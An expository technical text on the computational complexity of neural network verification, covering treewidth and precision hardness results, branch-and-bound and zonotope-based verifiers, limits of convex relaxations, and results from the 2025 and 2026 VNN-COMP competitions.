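Treewidth measures how close a graph is to being a tree. To compute it, we cover the graph with overlapping groups of vertices called bags and arrange the bags in a tree. Both ends of every edge must appear together in some bag, and the bags containing any one vertex must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the smallest possible size of the largest bag. A tree with at least one edge has treewidth 1.

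Many NP-hard graph problems are FPT in treewidth because an algorithm can process the bags of a tree decomposition one at a time and store only the possible states of the vertices in the current bag. The graph of a neural network has a vertex for each input, neuron and output, and an edge for each nonzero weight.

For verification, small treewidth isn't enough even when it is 4. A reduction from subset sum shows this. The problem is to decide whether some of the given whole numbers add up to a target. With the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 8, we take the box [0, 1]³ as the input region and the network

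g(x) = 3|x₁ − ½| + 5|x₂ − ½| + 8|x₃ − ½| − |3x₁ + 5x₂ + 8x₃ − 8| − 7.5.

Each input is 1 if we use the number and 0 if we leave it out. Each absolute value takes two neurons, so the network has eight hidden neurons.

| Input | Weighted sum | First three terms | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 8 | 8 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 8 | 8 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 11 | 8 | −2.5 |
| (1, 0, 0.625) | 8 | 5 | −2.5 |

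The first two rows are the two solutions, 3 + 5 and 8 alone. In the last row, the weighted sum is right only because the input uses part of the number 8.

If no selection reaches the target, the output is at most −0.5 everywhere in the box. Let q be the sum of the inputs' distances to the nearer of 0 and 1, each multiplied by the corresponding number. The first three terms add up to 8 − q. Rounding all inputs changes the weighted sum by at most q, and the rounded sum differs from the target by at least 1, so the original sum differs from the target by at least 1 − q. The output is therefore at most 8 − q − (1 − q) − 7.5 = −0.5. The same construction works for any list of positive whole numbers.

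To bound the treewidth, we put the output and the two neurons of the last absolute value into every bag. For each input, we use two neighboring bags, one for each of its two neurons, and add the input to both. Every bag has five vertices, so the treewidth is at most 4 for any number of inputs. Since subset sum is NP-hard, verification is para-NP-hard with treewidth as the parameter.

This proof needs large weights, because subset sum is easy when the numbers are small. An algorithm that goes through the bags has to remember which partial sums are possible. For 3, 5 and 8, these are 0, 3, 5, 8, 11, 13 and 16. For 100 numbers with 30 digits each, there can be far too many to list.

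However, small weights don't make verification FPT in treewidth. In any network with one hidden layer and one output, every edge touches an input or the output, so bags containing all d inputs, the output and one hidden neuron give a treewidth of at most d + 1. The clique network has k inputs, so its treewidth is at most k + 1. Positivity is therefore W[1]-hard with respect to treewidth even when the network's numbers are short, and it remains W[1]-hard when d is added as a parameter.

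Ganian et al. found a tractable case involving treewidth, but it concerns training quantized networks. Their FPT result for small input dimension and width still holds, under the same additional conditions, if treewidth replaces width.

### Input precision

Inputs in practice have limited precision. If each of the d input coordinates has b bits, there are 2^(bd) possible inputs, and a verifier can evaluate the network on all of them. Verification over these inputs is therefore FPT in b and d together, for any width and depth.

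Five inputs of 8 bits each have about 1.1 × 10^12 combinations, which would take about 13 days to test at a million evaluations per second. With 16 bits each, testing every combination would take 38 billion years. An image with 784 pixels of 8 bits each has 2^6272 possible values.

This test checks only representable inputs, so it can miss a counterexample that lies between two of them, which exact verification over the real numbers would find. Such a counterexample may not matter for a camera that produces only 8-bit pixels, but it might for a sensor reading that the software later averages or rescales.

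Exhaustive testing is consistent with the hardness results for small d, because the hard instances need more precision as the graph grows. In the six-vertex clique network, the largest label is 21, so 5 bits per input are enough, and testing all 2^15 = 32,768 combinations of whole numbers finds the triangle if there is one. In general, the labels go up to |V|³, so b is about 3 · log₂|V| and 2^(bd) is about |V|^(3d). The exponent again grows in proportion to d, as the lower bound requires. With a fixed number of bits, each input could represent only a fixed number of vertices, which would limit the size of the graph.

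The same instances show that the exponent bd is optimal up to a constant factor. An algorithm that ran in 2^o(bd) · poly(N) steps would find a multicolored clique in |V|^o(k) time, up to a factor that depends only on k, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis rules this out. Low precision alone doesn't make verification tractable, since 3-SAT can be encoded with one bit per input.

Precision also explains why deep networks with a single input can be hard to verify. The 60-digit input of the digit-reading network takes about 200 bits. If the input had only 16 bits, evaluating the network on all 65,536 possible values would be enough to verify it at any depth.

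## What the limits mean for practical verifiers

Most practical verifiers compute bounds that cover many of a network's linear regions at once, rather than listing every region, and divide the problem only where the bounds are too loose. This can still take exponential time, as we would expect from the hardness results. But the best verifiers can check small aircraft controllers in seconds, even though the general upper bound on the number of regions in these networks is about 10^51.

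### Bounding and splitting

A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Most complete verifiers use a method known as branch and bound:

1. Search for a counterexample, for instance by following the network's gradient from random starting points. Stop if the search finds one.
2. Compute an upper bound on the output over the whole input region. If the bound is low enough to prove the property, stop.
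3. Otherwise, split the problem into two parts and treat each part in the same way.

The bound in step 2 comes from a convex relaxation, which replaces the graph of each unstable neuron with a convex set that contains it. Suppose a neuron's preactivation z lies between −a and b, where a and b are positive. The smallest convex set that contains the graph of max(0, z) on this interval is a triangle, and its upper side gives

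max(0, z) ≤ b(z + a)/(a + b).

For example, the network f(x) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) computes the larger of its two inputs. On the unit square, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the relaxation gives f(x) ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2. This bound reaches 1.5, although the true maximum of f is 1. The verifier therefore has to split to prove that the output never exceeds 1.3.

A verifier can split on the neuron. The output is x₁ where the neuron is on and x₂ where it is off. Both are at most 1, so a single split completes the proof.

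The other option is to split on an input coordinate:

| Part of the square | Range of x₁ − x₂ | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|---|
| whole square | −1 to 1 | 1.5 |
| x₁ ≤ ½ | −1 to ½ | 1.17 |
| x₁ ≥ ½ | −½ to 1 | 1.33 |
| x₁ ≥ ½ and x₂ ≤ ½ | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| x₁ ≥ ½ and x₂ ≥ ½ | −½ to ½ | 1.25 |

Two splits are enough here. But if the limit were exactly 1, halving the inputs would never finish, because a square of side s in the corner at (1, 1) has the bound 1 + s/2. A verifier that splits only inputs therefore needs some margin between the true maximum and the limit.

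The worst-case number of subproblems depends on whether the verifier splits neurons or inputs. Splitting neurons produces at most 2^u subproblems, where u is the number of unstable neurons. Splitting each of the d input coordinates into t parts produces t^d boxes. As in a grid search, t depends on the margin and on how steep the network is, and for the clique networks it has to grow with the graph.

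Verifiers use both kinds of split. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe 13 verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on an annual contest that began in 2020. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ones. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits both at the same time. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, adapts a technique from SAT solvers, which learn a new constraint from each dead end to avoid repeating it.

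The winner, α,β-CROWN, mainly improves the bounds. On the lower side of the triangle, max(0, z) ≥ αz holds for every α between 0 and 1. The program adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to get the best bound, and it works on many subproblems at once on a graphics processor. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the developers' description of a further step, which removes parts of a subproblem that can't contain a counterexample. The developers say this step reduced running time by more than half when they verified the stability of neural controllers.

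### Carrying a zonotope through the network

The heuristic methods that Froese and colleagues list include two that use zonotopes, DeepZ and ZonoDual. DeepZ encloses the possible values of each layer's neurons in a zonotope and computes the next layer's zonotope from it.

In the two-sensor example, let both readings lie between 0.3 and 0.7. We can write them as x₁ = 0.5 + 0.2ε₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.2ε₂, with ε₁ and ε₂ between −1 and 1. The first neuron's preactivation is z = 0.2ε₁ − 0.2ε₂, which lies between −0.4 and 0.4.

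The ReLU bends at 0, so the exact set of outputs isn't a zonotope. DeepZ therefore encloses the graph in a parallelogram, here between the lines z/2 and z/2 + 0.2. A new factor ε₃ records the position between the two lines:

h₁ = z/2 + 0.1 + 0.1ε₃.

The second neuron's preactivation is −z, so h₂ = −z/2 + 0.1 + 0.1ε₄. When we add the two neurons and subtract 0.5, z cancels and the output is

−0.3 + 0.1ε₃ + 0.1ε₄.

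This is at most −0.1, which is the true maximum. Interval arithmetic would allow each neuron to be 0.4 independently of the other, giving an upper bound of 0.3, so it couldn't rule out an alarm.

Only unstable neurons add generators, one each. Checking a condition v·y ≤ c on the final zonotope is easy because the largest value of v·y over the zonotope is its value at the center plus the sum of |v·g| over all generators g.

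Propagating a zonotope is therefore a different task from testing containment. In the containment problem, the two zonotopes come from the network's weights, and one contains the other exactly when the property holds, so deciding containment is as hard as verification. DeepZ's zonotope contains all the neuron values that can occur, and usually others. Its final test takes one sum per condition, but the property may still hold if the test fails. The verifier needs a containment test only if the allowed outputs also form a zonotope given by generators, as with invariant sets in control engineering. It can then use one of the approximation methods for containment.

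ZonoDual (2022) separates the layers by giving each one its own copy of the values it shares with its neighbor. It multiplies each difference between the copies by a Lagrange multiplier and adds the result to the objective. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound on the output, and ZonoDual adjusts them to improve the bound. The remaining problem for each layer is to optimize a network with one hidden layer over a zonotope.

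This problem is W[1]-hard with respect to the zonotope's dimension. ZonoDual therefore replaces the zonotope with a larger set, built from low-dimensional zonotopes, that it can optimize over quickly. The bound remains valid but may be looser.

### What relaxations cannot prove

Verification is coNP-hard, so no polynomial-time relaxation can give exact bounds for every network unless P = NP. Two papers prove limits that hold whether or not P = NP.

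Baader and co-workers showed in 2024 that no ReLU network computing the larger of two inputs gets exact bounds on every box from a relaxation that treats each neuron separately. Another network for the same function might improve on the loose bound of 1.5 on the unit square, but it would still give inexact bounds on some other box.

Later relaxations bound several neurons jointly. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (ICLR 2026) proved that these are incomplete too, even if they use the tightest convex set for any fixed number of neurons and layers.

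A network with one input x between −1 and 1 illustrates the difficulty. Let the first hidden layer compute h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and let the rest of the network compute

min(h₁, h₂) = h₁ − max(0, h₁ − h₂).

At least one of h₁ and h₂ is always 0, so the output is always 0. The possible pairs (h₁, h₂) form an L with its ends at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any convex set that contains the L also contains the point (½, ½), where the minimum of h₁ and h₂ is ½. If the verifier passes only a convex set from the first hidden layer to the second, it can't prove an upper bound below ½ on the output.

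A relaxation that covers both layers together can prove that the output is 0. But we can insert layers that pass h₁ and h₂ on unchanged, until no group of layers the relaxation treats jointly contains both the start and the end of the calculation.

Splitting the input at x = 0 solves the problem, because the possible pairs on each side form a line segment, which is convex. Mao and co-workers proved that multi-neuron relaxations become exact in general if the verifier divides the input region into suitable convex pieces. Adding a polynomial number of well-chosen neurons to the network also makes them exact. Neither method gives a polynomial-time verifier unless P = NP, since there may be exponentially many pieces, and computing a tight relaxation of many neurons can take exponential time.

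### The ACAS Xu networks

The 45 collision-avoidance networks from *Reluplex*, known as ACAS Xu, show how far practice can be from the worst case. Each has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The region bound n^((ℓ−1)d) is

50^(6·5) = 50^30 ≈ 10^51.

This bound overstates the worst case. Fifty hyperplanes in five dimensions make at most 2,369,936 cells, and the sixth power of that is about 1.8 × 10^38. At a million linear programs per second, a verifier would still need about 6 × 10^24 years to check that many regions. Hanin and Rolnick's estimate for random networks, s^d/d!, is much lower. For 300 neurons it gives about 2 × 10^10 regions, which would take between five and six hours at the same rate.

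The competition's ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances, each pairing a network with a property. Ladner and colleagues set a time limit of 116 seconds per instance. Three programs, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. PyRAT took less than three seconds on nearly all of them. On one of the harder instances, the three programs took between 12.9 and 18.1 seconds. Verification originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

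Another entry, SuperSimple from RWTH Aachen University, is deliberately basic. It searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds for the whole input region, but it never splits. It found 38 of the 47 counterexamples and 54 of the 139 proofs. The other 85 proofs needed either splitting or better bounds than SuperSimple computes.

This is consistent with the lower bounds, which set no minimum time for networks with five inputs. A network of this shape has at most 10^51 regions, and a verifier that bounds many regions at once doesn't have to visit each one.

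### Results on other networks

In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the competition's main track, or 94%. Vibecheck solved 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN ranked ahead of NeuralSAT in 2025, followed by PyRAT. Vibecheck was new in 2026. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

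The overall percentages depend on which benchmarks the organizers include. Nearly a third of all instances come from safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers with only 128 hidden neurons. The two best programs solved all of its instances. Without safeNLP, the overall percentage for α,β-CROWN is 91%.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Average time limit | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
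| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 | 92 of 186 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 | 823 of 1,080 |
| CORA | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 30 s | 152 of 180 | 147 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 | 33 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 100 s | 177 of 200 | 35 of 200 |

SuperSimple's numbers in the last two rows are low partly because the benchmarks' designers removed properties that a simple bounding method could already prove. All of SuperSimple's successes there are counterexamples.

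A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network, VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties allow changes to only a single pixel, which probably leaves most neurons stable. A benchmark on the stability of a drone controller uses a network with only six inputs and 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, but PyRAT solved only eight, all by finding counterexamples.

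A benchmark called Relusplitter tests the effect of unstable neurons directly. It rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but have more unstable neurons. For instance, if a neuron is always on and its value z lies between 1 and 3, we can replace it using

z = 2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z),

where both new neurons are unstable. The two best programs solved all 120 instances, PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple 52. The set mixes original and rewritten networks, and the rewritten ones have three times as much time, so these totals don't show how much harder the rewriting makes a network.

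Practical verifiers, unlike exact algorithms, also calculate with rounded numbers, so a counterexample very close to the limit may no longer hold when another program evaluates the same network. In 2026 the organizers therefore began to require that the input of a counterexample satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output missed its constraint by at most 10^−4, the program still received its points, but the organizers didn't use the counterexample to penalize a program that had reported a proof.

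Verifiers also make errors. NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong or incomplete answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The scoring deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one.

### Making networks easier to verify

Engineers can train networks that are easier to verify instead of improving the verifier. Certified training adds a penalty based on the bounds that a verifier would compute. With interval bounds, the penalty favors weights that keep every neuron's range narrow, so fewer ranges include 0 and fewer neurons are unstable.

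Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers for the 2026 competition with a method of this kind, which combines interval bounds with examples from simulated attacks. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness. A perturbation of 2/255 changes each color value by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

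| Images and perturbation | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

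The loss of accuracy is large. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 84% for the standard network at 2/255 and 57% at 8/255. Some of this loss comes from requiring robustness at all, so making verification easier doesn't explain all of it.

Timeouts also make the first two rows hard to compare. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but its true value could be as high as 74.6% if every property that timed out is provable, compared with at most 72.6% for the standard network. We don't know which network is more robust because the verifier timed out too often.

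Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out. The competition used 60 of these problems, deliberately including many difficult ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them.

Another approach is to restrict the architecture. Input-convex networks help only if the verified quantity is convex, and the difference between two class scores generally isn't. The two-level lattice networks of Ferlez and Shoukry keep depth out of the exponent of the running time, but they may need far more neurons than a deep network that computes the same function. This isn't always a disadvantage, because a lattice network stores each affine function only once, even one used in many separate regions.

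The 2026 competition included 32 lattice networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters. The general-purpose verifiers α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT solved all of them, so a special architecture may not be necessary when a network has only two inputs.

Engineers can also accept incomplete answers and treat an image as vulnerable if the verifier fails to prove it robust. Certified accuracy follows this rule, which is safe but may be too pessimistic. Some programs instead offer a statistical guarantee. They can scale to larger networks but allow a small probability of error.

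Testing many points without proving a bound is riskier. SobolBox reports that a property holds if its search finds no violation, and it received two penalties for wrong answers on a benchmark of image-generating networks. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard search methods. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, PyRAT seven and CORA none.

### Two readings of the hardness results

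Froese and colleagues conclude that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, simple enumeration is essentially optimal for these problems. This suggests that a verifier can do much better only by using heuristics that may fail on some networks or by exploiting special structure, such as the nonnegative weights of input-convex networks.

The hard networks are arguably artificial. They encode graphs and formulas, and training seems unlikely to produce thousands of narrow spikes at the elements of a Sidon set. Hanin and Rolnick measured trained networks and found far fewer regions than the worst-case bound allows, which supports this view.

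The competition results for networks with few inputs also support it. Six main-track benchmarks contain only networks with at most six inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved 390 of their 391 instances. Some of these networks also contain components other than ReLU layers, and the hardness proofs don't require those components.

Even artificial networks can be easy to verify at moderate sizes. One benchmark encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses as networks with one hidden layer. The largest possible network has 700 hidden neurons and therefore up to 2^700 activation patterns. Four programs solved all 100 instances. Random formulas of this size are usually easy for modern SAT solvers too, although 3-SAT is NP-complete.

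On the same benchmark, the verifier NNV found all 50 counterexamples but none of the 50 proofs. This fits the theory, since only counterexamples are known to have short certificates in general.

The timeouts on image classifiers are evidence for the more pessimistic reading. After years of improvements, the best verifier still could not solve one in five CIFAR-100 instances within 100 seconds, or one in twenty certified-training problems within 1,000 seconds. But these networks have thousands of inputs, so we can learn little from the failures about whether small d helps. They are more relevant to the 2^u bound for unstable neurons.

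The benchmarks are also not a random sample of the networks people use. Their designers removed some easy instances and chose time limits that fit into a few hours. The participants voted on which benchmarks to include in the main track, and most teams could adjust their programs to each benchmark.

A more direct test of the theory would be to train networks for similar tasks with, say, 5, 10 and 20 inputs, and count the subproblems a verifier needs at a fixed margin. If the count grew as a power of the network's width, with an exponent proportional to d, trained networks would resemble the worst case. The competition benchmarks can't show this because the networks with more inputs also differ in size, task and training method.
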